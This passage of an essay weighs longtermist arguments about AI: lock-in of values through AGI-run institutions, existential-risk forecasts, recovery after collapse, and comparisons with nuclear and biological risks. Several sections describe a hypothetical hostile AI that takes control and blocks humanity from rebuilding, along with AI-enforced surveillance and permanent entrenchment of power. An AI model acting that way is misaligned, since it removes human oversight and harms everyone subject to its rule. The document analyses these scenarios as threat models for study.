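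Gloor worries mainly about suffering. An AI might create workers that can feel pain, simulate millions of years of evolution, including the animal suffering, or fight wars against other civilisations. Even an AI that tried to fill the universe with happy minds could cause enormous suffering if something went wrong in a small fraction of them. He expects most of the suffering to come from a few rare, extremely bad outcomes, just as the largest wars account for most war deaths.

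His argument works just as well for people who want the future to contain as much happiness as possible. The table uses invented numbers for three ways an AI could settle space.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Value if both count | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flourishing civilisation | 100 | 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Machines that feel nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploited or neglected minds | 10 | 50 | −40 | −50 |

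The stakes are 139 for someone who counts both happiness and suffering, and 50 for someone who counts only suffering. Both figures would be a million times larger if the AI settled a region a million times larger. The two people could therefore agree that AI should come first but want different outcomes from it. In this example, someone who counts only suffering would prefer the unfeeling machines to the flourishing civilisation, while the other person would regard the machines as an almost total loss.

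### How many lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about 10^13 stars, that computers powered by each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes at most about 10^17. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is then

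10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each digital mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives. Bostrom also made an estimate without digital minds. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, about 12 trillion times today's population.

The digital estimate requires a planet-sized computer around every star. The sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, which would leave 4 × 10^−16 joules for each operation. That is more than 100,000 times the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature, so the estimate seems physically possible. Bostrom mentions another estimate of 10^46 lives per century but does not rely on it, because it assumes that people could productively use all the energy now going to waste.

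The digital estimate also assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences. Gloor supports this with the example of a robot that has a perfect emulation of somebody's brain and pleads convincingly that it is conscious. But the robot would behave the same way whether or not it felt anything, so the example can't settle whether it would have experiences.

If digital minds can't be conscious, that weakens Gloor's argument more than Bostrom's. Gloor accepts that AI futures might then contain little suffering, since most of the minds he worries about would be digital. But for someone who values flourishing, a great deal could still be at stake, because a hostile AI might prevent 10^23 biological people from ever living.

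For people who are merely unsure about digital consciousness, a possibility they consider very unlikely can decide almost everything. If they give digital minds a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, the expected number of digital people is still 10^36, ten trillion times the biological estimate. Gloor's reply to the general complaint about tiny probabilities and huge numbers is that smarter-than-human AI and space settlement both fit the known laws of physics. This is a fair answer to people who think the whole scenario is fantasy, but it doesn't help with consciousness, because we can't tell from physics which systems are conscious.

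These numbers matter much less to people who don't think value grows with the number of good lives. Bostrom considers a view on which our main duties are to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster roughly comparable to poverty or disease. But if some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from settling space, they could lose an astronomical amount.

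Bostrom estimates what is at stake in settling space, no matter who settles it and even if they start late. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Gloor's argument that AI-centred futures have the highest stakes therefore also depends on AI determining what happens in the settled galaxies for a very long time.

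### How an institution could preserve its values

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky admitted that his case for lock-in was thin and relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later gave a much fuller account with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and conclude that an institution could use it to pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible, but don't try to show that anyone will do it.

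The institution first has to record its values in enough detail. Writing isn't enough, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as a brain emulation of one of the founders, or an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a new question came up, the institution could start the stored mind and ask it.

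It then has to protect the record from errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and reset any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, and the institution checks its copies annually. With three copies, a given bit is lost only if it flips in at least two of them in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. With 21 copies, it would have to flip in at least 11, a chance of about 4 × 10^−28. A mind that took up 10^15 bits would then have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing any error after a billion years. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less storage.

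This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep them on different continents and eventually on different planets.

Accurate storage doesn't ensure that the institution acts on its values. An AI that runs a government has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change what it wants. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AI systems may do the same. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions:

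- The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had already tested.
- Copies that had seen less of the world could supervise more experienced ones and block dangerous actions.
- For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders and compare their answers.

MacAskill compares the last of these to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

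Some arguments might change the mind of every copy that heard them. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether, but it might never learn to leave the Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could prevent this kind of drift, but they are less sure of this than that it could store its values or defend itself.

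The institution also has to enforce its values. Coups often succeed because soldiers or police support them or refuse to stop them. If AI systems that shared the institution's values did those jobs and produced its energy and equipment, the institution wouldn't depend on anyone else's cooperation. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

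*AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme form of surveillance in which one AI watches each person. In 2022, renting a computer with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour. At that price, watching 8.2 billion people around the clock would cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, several times world output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, this surveillance would cost less than 1 per cent of today's output. Less intrusive surveillance would probably be enough, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for long.

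Finally, the institution would have no succession problem. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something else. An AI doesn't age, and if it had copies elsewhere, it could survive an accident or assassination. It is unclear how much difference this would make by itself. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, most of the extra stability would have to come from loyal enforcement and the lack of serious rivals.

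### What could still end it

For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of failure can be at most about 7 in 10 million. Natural disasters probably wouldn't prevent an institution from lasting that long. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that the chance of natural disasters destroying humanity or causing a permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as vulnerable as ours would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years. An AI civilisation would be more robust, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, and computers could run on nuclear power.

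An attack from inside seems a more serious danger. The paper's main uncertainty about enforcement is cybersecurity, since a single flaw might affect every copy of the same software, in which case having many copies would give no protection. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the institution when they met, though the paper's preferred models suggest that this is probably billions of years away. Beyond that, the institution would eventually run out of usable energy.

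The founders might also choose values that allow change. An institution could permanently protect democratic voting or moral reflection while leaving everything else open. The authors admit that perhaps hardly anybody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later revise.

### Entrenchment a few years at a time

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that rulers wouldn't need the technology for permanent control from the start. A world government might first secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

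Whether a government could stay in power for a million years depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Seventeen periods, the first lasting 10 years and each later one twice as long as the one before, add up to more than a million years. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all is only 17 per cent. But if its risk of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves every period after that, its chance is 81 per cent. So a government has to keep finding better ways to protect itself, which is plausible while technology is advancing quickly.

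MacAskill also describes ways that power and beliefs could become entrenched without AI-run institutions. Rulers who never aged could stay in power themselves. People who could design their children or their AI systems could make them approve of the existing order, and a dictator with such subjects wouldn't need to watch them. People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer, for example, might remove their own ability to doubt. Medicine and genetics could make some of this possible without AI, but MacAskill expects AI to bring all of it much sooner by speeding up research.

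He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread). He thinks most of that reduction will come from something other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as one country becoming dominant. The estimate is a personal judgement and isn't based on a model.

MacAskill also gives an example that counts against Gloor's contrast between AI and everything else. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution. If the United States builds superintelligence first and then creates AI-run institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future without knowing anything about AI. Work on laws and institutions today might have similarly lasting effects if AI later locks them in place.

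### Values that survive but lose influence

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post about MacAskill's book, calls it contentious that society is easy to shape now and will become rigid later, and even that people can shape the values of future society at all. In the book, MacAskill compares society to molten glass that may cool and set. He has since answered the objection that history is always in flux by pointing out that a roulette ball is unpredictable until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that constant change can end, but not that social change will, so his case depends on whether technology can remove the causes of change.

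In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) accepts that the future could be very large and matter a great deal, but thinks MacAskill's concept of lock-in mixes up different things. The values somebody holds can differ from the values that control events, since an AI could keep exactly the same goals forever and still lose its influence to others. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Hanson's much earlier work on space settlement for an alternative vision along these lines, in which colonists vary and selection favours those who spread most successfully.

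Suppose a group with fixed values controls 99 per cent of all resources and another group controls 1 per cent. If the smaller group's resources grow faster by 0.1 percentage points a year, it will catch up in about 4,600 years, and the first group's values will no longer dominate even if nobody has changed their mind.

Supporters of the lock-in hypothesis have three replies. A dominant institution could prevent competitors from growing. It could also expand as fast as anyone else and pursue its ultimate goals later, so its values wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. And once every star has an owner, nobody can get ahead by claiming new ones. If star systems are easy to defend, owners could then keep their shares indefinitely.

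Postponement only works for some values. A group that insists on protecting wild planets, or on giving its people good lives now, would have to spend resources that its rivals could put into expansion. Some set of values might therefore still become permanent, but competition would decide which, and the goals of the first superintelligence would matter less than Gloor supposes.

Vinding doubts that AI would have such fixed goals. He expects most capable software to keep doing many separate jobs without one supreme goal, and thinks it would be extremely hard to make all of a machine's abilities serve a single perverse aim. If he is also right that no single system could overpower the rest of civilisation, even an AI with perfectly stable goals would have to bargain with everyone else.

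*AGI and Lock-in* has a good answer on goals, because its institution doesn't depend on finding one simple aim inside a machine. A stored mind could interpret a complicated constitution, and other systems could check that everyone followed it. The paper's answer on competition is weaker. Most of its argument for stability assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which Vinding thinks no AI system is likely to achieve. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that such an institution would be feasible if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to create it.

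According to Lantz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson treats fear of AI as part of a broader fear of the future and of changing values. On this view, if our human descendants will eventually have values as strange to us as an AI's, preventing an AI takeover saves less than it seems to. But people can come to hold very different values and still care about pain, friendship and their children. The loss from an AI takeover depends on how far humans would keep these concerns and the AI would lack them.

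### If several powers share control

Lock-in could happen without a single ruler. MacAskill argues that individual countries could use AI to lock in their own constitutions, and that two countries could sign a treaty and design their military and police AI systems to enforce it. Each side would need to verify what the other's systems had been built to do, which would require great advances in understanding how AI systems work internally. Some governments might want such treaties to avoid war.

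Defence might also become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. In the past, such periods ended when someone invented a better weapon, but new weapons would stop appearing once technology approached its limits. The initial division of space would then matter enormously. If governments auctioned star systems, the richest buyers might keep their advantage permanently. If the first arrivals could keep what they found, the advantage would go to whoever could launch the most ships.

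Shared control makes the future less dependent on any one set of goals. If ten powers held equal and permanent shares, improving the values of one would improve only about a tenth of the future. But work on a treaty between them, or on how they divide resources, could affect all of it. As much would be at stake as under a single ruler, but more of it would depend on relations between the powers.

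MacAskill seems to prefer some sharing of power. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. He also argued against locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future, since they may contain mistakes that nobody can see yet. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests that a society might be able to use a few years of careful debate to secure a longer period of reflection, just as a short period of entrenchment can lead to a longer one.

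### Why survival may be the smaller part

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that how good the future is if humanity survives AI may matter more than whether humanity survives it. He calls the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future "Surviving" (S). "Flourishing" (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid that outcome, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If near-worthless futures count as zero, the expected value of the future is S × F.

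He illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future that is 10 per cent as good as it could be. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise S by 20 percentage points and add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise F by 90 points and add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. That is 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

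S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect flourishing relative to gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 |

These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. The gap is much narrower for small improvements. With the figures in the first row, one more percentage point of flourishing is worth 8 times as much as one more point of survival. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have comparable priority.

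The comparison between survival and flourishing also depends on moral views. If value keeps growing in proportion to how well people use the galaxy's resources, a society that most people would call a utopia might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. On a view that gives less and less weight to further improvements, the same society might achieve 90 per cent of it. If the chance of survival (S) is 0.8 and the share of possible value we would expect if we survive (F) is 0.9, perfect flourishing would add only 0.44 times as much value as certain survival. The two add the same amount when S and F are equal, and survival adds more when F is higher, so anyone who thinks a surviving civilisation would probably do nearly as well as possible should still put survival first.

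MacAskill focuses on making good futures better and mostly sets aside futures that are worse than nothing. He suspects that pursuing the best outcomes is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain. Gloor would disagree, but very bad futures also lower F, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, so both have reason to care about how that future goes.

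AI could matter enormously even if it had no chance of causing extinction. Suppose everyone knew how to make AI systems obey their owners. A dictator could still use them to hold power permanently, a society could mistreat billions of conscious digital workers, or a few governments could divide up space in a way nobody could later correct. *Better Futures* recommends work on preventing concentrations of power, giving AI good values that it can reflect on, and deciding fairly how to divide up space and what rights digital beings should have.

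MacAskill observes that an AI that killed or disempowered everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. This counts as a loss to the far future only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Human extinction from another cause might not leave our part of the universe empty either. He thinks there is a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, provided most other mammals survived, and about an even chance that aliens would settle the region if no successor from Earth did. Taking both chances as 50 per cent, there is a one in four chance that it would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as us, preventing extinction is worth about a quarter of what people usually assume.

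The case for flourishing still depends on improvements that last. If a better society's advantage halved every thousand years, its total benefit would equal about 1,400 years of the initial advantage, which is trivial in a future of a billion years. A society could avoid that loss by using AI to protect its achievements, but it could preserve its worst mistakes the same way.

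## Whether other catastrophes deserve equal weight

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and lasting totalitarian rule could also end civilisation or permanently change its direction. If they are about as dangerous as AI, AI should be one concern among several.

Judging this objection requires estimating, for each danger, the chance that it happens and the chance that it then changes the far future permanently. A war that killed two billion people would be the worst event in history, but its effect on the world 100,000 years from now would depend on what the survivors' descendants did. Suppose such a war has a 4 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 2 per cent chance of doing permanent damage. The overall chance of permanent damage from the war is then 0.08 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for an event that is a quarter as likely but does permanent damage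 half the time.

### The published figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six. He gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his request that readers not treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant them only to show the right order of magnitude.

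The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had good records of predicting events a year or two ahead, and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in a particular danger. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with their own group, then with the other group, and finally saw what other teams had written. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so on the longer-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

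In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100, with Ord's estimates for 2120 in the last column.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
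|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. On their figures, about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, compared with 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. On the specialists' figures, the ratios are 1 in 15 for nuclear weapons, 1 in 4 for AI and 1 in 3 for engineered pathogens. These ratios are rough, because each is one median divided by another, and the ratio for pathogens comes from only seven people. Different specialists estimated each danger, so their figures don't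 show how any one group ranked them. Ord, who estimated all three risks himself, puts engineered pandemics much closer to AI than he puts nuclear war.

Ord's figures aren't directly comparable with the others. He would count an AI permanently taking control but leaving people alive as an existential catastrophe, but under the tournament's definitions it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction.

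The tournament also had no question on how likely climate change was to cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimates for the causes it did cover, including natural disasters such as asteroids, add up to about 8 per cent, against 9 per cent for all causes together. That seems to leave little probability for climate change, although the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes.

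### How far to trust them

The historical record does little to narrow estimates of nuclear risk. Some forecasters used the rule of three, which says that if something hasn't happened in n years, we can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. After 77 years of nuclear weapons, the upper limit was about 3.9 per cent a year. That limit is loose, since a constant risk that high would make a catastrophe 95 per cent likely by 2100. Whether a nuclear war would cause extinction depends largely on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Forecasters disagreed sharply about nuclear winter models.

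Pandemics have a longer record, though engineered pathogens have no comparable one. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that participants' most common estimate based on the past was a 0.3 to 0.35 per cent chance each year of a pathogen killing more than 1 per cent of humanity, which implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. For natural pathogens, superforecasters gave only 3.6 per cent and specialists 8.1 per cent, mostly because they thought modern medicine had made the world safer.

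The groups disagreed most about AI, and months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones.

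The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction that were about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. People who had already thought hard about extinction were probably less easily swayed, but even a much smaller effect could change the results a great deal.

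The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of the first 38 forecasting questions with known answers, shows that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

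This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because a person can misjudge how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The two groups were also about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-run risk they expected.

The tournament's follow-up survey helps separate these two questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that participants also estimated the risk on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI specialists' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Someone confident that such AI will arrive by 2070 should use the higher figures, even if they trust the superforecasters about everything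 else. On the superforecasters' numbers, AI would then be over 13 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

A newer estimate gives AI an even larger share. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that in February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 per cent, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. The site's scoring encourages optimism, because forecasters who wrongly predicted survival would not be alive to lose points. Users also choose which questions to answer, so people interested in AI may be overrepresented.

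Ord (2024) argues in *The Precipice revisited* that the danger of nuclear war has grown since his book because of the Russian invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. He finds the evidence on pandemics mixed, since COVID-19 exposed weak institutions but also led to faster vaccine development. None of these estimates reflects the AI developments of 2026, and the tournament's estimates are now four years old.

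### Whether survivors would rebuild

Nuclear war and most pandemics would probably leave survivors. Forecasters in the tournament noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. One study estimates that a nuclear war could disrupt the climate and cause a famine affecting more than five billion people, which would still leave about three billion.

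Survivors of a catastrophe would have a lot of time to recover. If only 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 0.1 per cent a year, their descendants would reach today's population in about 14,000 years. At 0.5 per cent a year, it would take less than 3,000. Such delays are enormous by historical standards but trivial in a future of millions of years. People also invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it didn't depend on one lucky accident. Survivors would start with domesticated crops, books and refined metal from ruined cities.

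Industry may be harder to restart than farming. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so survivors might have to rely on charcoal, wind and running water at first. They would need to make steel, fertiliser and eventually electricity without the cheap energy that the first industrial countries had. This could slow recovery, but the loss of industry would be permanent only if every attempt to rebuild it failed for as long as people survived, including attempts by societies that knew from the ruins what was possible.

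Knowledge might also disappear. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, distinguish between knowing what a bicycle is and knowing how to ride one. A library could preserve the first kind of knowledge but not the second, and later readers might not understand what they found. They suggest storing kits of basic knowledge for survivors, much as the Svalbard vault stores over a million samples of crop seeds. This loss, too, seems more likely to delay recovery than to prevent it.

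A civilisation that recovers from a catastrophe might have worse values than ours. If slavery ended because of particular campaigns, and not because industrial societies always abandon it, a second industrial civilisation could have slaves and build advanced AI to serve their owners. But its values could also be better than ours. Rebuilding makes the future worse on average only if our values are better than those a new civilisation would be likely to develop, or if the catastrophe makes cruelty and distrust more common.

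Whether nuclear war could deserve as much weight as AI depends on how often humanity would fail to recover. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that humanity survives at 3.9 per cent. If about 8 per cent of those catastrophes permanently ruined the future, nuclear weapons would pose as great a permanent risk as extinction from AI. If the same share of survivable AI catastrophes also ruined the future permanently, that share would have to be 14 per cent for the two risks to be equal. Under this second assumption, the specialists' figures make the permanent risk from AI greater whatever the share, because they put higher chances on AI causing both extinction and survivable catastrophes.

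### What a simulation can add

Blanco and her co-authors simulated ten possible civilisations over 1,000 years. Each begins with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year, while its technology improves steadily. It collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then stands still for some decades, recovers part of its original resources and starts again.

In one scenario, a low-impact farming society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then stays dormant for 100 years and recovers a tenth of its original stock, 60 units, which lasts only 24 years before the next collapse. Because this cycle repeats, the society is active for just 38 per cent of the millennium. Seven of the ten civilisations collapsed in every run, and the most successful of the seven was active 91 per cent of the time. Using resources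 more slowly and recovering more of them usually made the biggest difference. Reducing the risk of random disasters mattered most in only one scenario, a high-tech society that faced many of them.

Blanco and colleagues chose most of these values to fit their scenarios and say that the values don't come from observation. More importantly for the far future, the model's rules require a recovery after every collapse, so the simulation can show how often a civilisation might be interrupted but can't test whether survivors would rebuild. It also treats hostile AI as one of the random disasters, with the same recovery as any other. This leaves out a possible difference in how permanent the damage would be, which the whole comparison depends on. The simulation can't test fears about lost knowledge either, because technology in the model affects neither resource use nor the speed of recovery, so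 losing more of it makes almost no difference to the results.

### Totalitarian rule without AI

A worldwide totalitarian state could ruin the future without killing many people. But it would have to last to count as an existential catastrophe, and human rulers have found that difficult. If such a state had a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be about 0.004 per cent. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, which suggests a somewhat higher yearly chance of falling.

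Unlike the Soviet Union, a world state would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no richer neighbours to make its citizens envious. North Korea shows that isolation and hereditary rule can keep a totalitarian government in power for more than 75 years. The medical and genetic methods that MacAskill describes might further strengthen a world state's control.

A totalitarian world state without AI would still depend on people to enforce its orders. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million, yet the regime collapsed within weeks once its forces held back from shooting at the crowds. A world state would need millions of loyal officers in every generation, and its ruling families and regional governors could fight among themselves. AI enforcers could remove much of this weakness. So totalitarian states that last a few generations could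 probably arise without AI, but most of those that last for thousands of years would probably need it. Preventing dictatorship remains important, but much of its importance for the far future comes from scenarios in which AI is central.

### How the dangers affect one another

AI could make pandemics more dangerous. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites research suggesting that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been a lack of specialist skill, not materials. A language model could supply some of that skill. One early experiment used such models as tutors for this purpose, though critics complained that it didn't compare them with an ordinary web search. AI might later remove the danger by producing better defences, but a few years in which it helped attackers more than defenders could be enough for a catastrophe.

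AI could make nuclear war more or less likely. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might attack before that happened, but AI might also help both sides monitor a treaty. Severe climate change could increase the danger of war by causing famine and mass migration, even if it came nowhere near killing everyone itself.

These connections make it easy to count the same disaster twice. Suppose someone gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and engineered pandemics 3 per cent, but a pandemic designed with AI accounts for 1 percentage point of each. The combined risk is 12 per cent, not 13. The tournament may have had this problem, because Williams suggests that some biorisk specialists might have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen. Growiec and Prettner avoid double counting by considering only AI takeover, but their figures leave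 out accidents and people who misuse AI.

It can be more useful to ask what would prevent a disaster than to decide whether it counts as an AI disaster or some other kind. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that terrorists use AI to design a pandemic that ends civilisation. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would stop half of these attempts, and safeguards in the AI systems would independently stop half. Either measure alone would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, but both together would lower it by only 1.5 points, so adding their separate effects would overstate their combined benefit.

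An earlier catastrophe could also prevent AI or change who builds it. A war that destroyed the chip industry might delay AI by decades, and a country that stayed out of the war might then develop it first. If the catastrophe were permanent, AI might never arrive. Suppose that, without an earlier catastrophe, advanced AI has a 50 per cent chance of going well, a 20 per cent chance of going badly and a 30 per cent chance of never being built. A 10 per cent chance of an earlier permanent catastrophe would lower each of these probabilities by a tenth.

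| Outcome | No earlier catastrophe possible | 10% chance of an earlier permanent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI goes well | 50% | 45% |
| Advanced AI goes badly | 20% | 18% |
| Nobody builds advanced AI | 30% | 27% |
| Earlier permanent catastrophe | 0% | 10% |

If only the first outcome has value, and that value is 100, the future is worth 45 on average. Removing the earlier danger would raise this to 50. Making all the bad AI outcomes go well would raise it to 63, and doing both would raise it to 70. Doing both adds 25, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains (5 + 18 = 23), because making AI safe is worth more when the world is more likely to survive long enough to build it.

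The 10 per cent figure is probably much too high if AI arrives soon. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at only 1.83 per cent, and most such catastrophes would leave survivors. If AI arrives at the end of the century or later, all the other catastrophes have more time to happen first, and preventing them matters more relative to AI.

### The case for equal weight and the case against it

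Someone arguing for equal weight could cite the superforecasters' view that nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity this century. On those forecasts, nuclear weapons match extinction from AI if civilisation has an 8 per cent chance of failing to recover from collapse. Nobody has seen a global industrial civilisation recover from collapse, so they could argue that a lower estimate would be rash. The high estimates for AI come disproportionately from people who were already worried about it. Many of the ways AI might do enormous harm involve a pathogen, a nuclear war or a dictator, so protection against those dangers is useful whether or not AI is the cause.

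This is a good argument for taking nuclear war and engineered pandemics very seriously, but it doesn't show that they deserve as much weight as AI. In the tournament's extinction figures, the risk from AI is about 4.4 times the combined risk from nuclear weapons and pathogens among superforecasters, and 1.9 times among specialists. In Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe, it is about 2.9 times. The estimates vary enormously in size, but all are highest for AI. The tournament's early results also suggest that participants underestimated how fast AI would develop, which would have made their estimates of AI risk too low.

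The main reason to expect AI catastrophes to be more permanent is that a hostile AI could remain after taking control. Survivors of a pandemic or nuclear war could rebuild without an enemy trying to stop them, because a virus can't plan and a nuclear war ends when the weapons or the people willing to fire them run out. An AI that had defeated humanity could watch for any attempt to rebuild and stop it, even if it never hunted down the last people on remote islands. The difference would be much smaller if the AI destroyed itself along with the power stations and factories it needed, or if the harm came from an accident that left nothing in control.

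In Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics come closest to matching AI. The makers of a pathogen could try to give it a long incubation period and a high death rate, or release several at once. The median estimate of seven biorisk specialists was a 1 per cent chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate was a hundred times lower, and Williams reports that the tournament's experts as a whole also thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. On the tournament's extinction figures, engineered pandemics deserve about a third as much weight as AI if the biorisk specialists are right, but less than a thirtieth if the superforecasters are right.

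## How to assign probabilities to the categories

Estimating how likely the different kinds of future are requires categories that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. A list of dangers with a percentage beside each doesn't provide this. The way somebody divides up the future can also change the probabilities they give, even if they learn nothing new.

### Equal shares

Suppose someone has no idea what the far future holds and gives every category on their list the same probability. If the list is "AI or stagnation", AI gets one half. If it is "AI, stagnation, collapse or human enhancement", AI gets a quarter. They could bring AI back to one half by splitting it into "one system in control", "many competing systems" and "brain emulations", since AI would then have three of the six entries.

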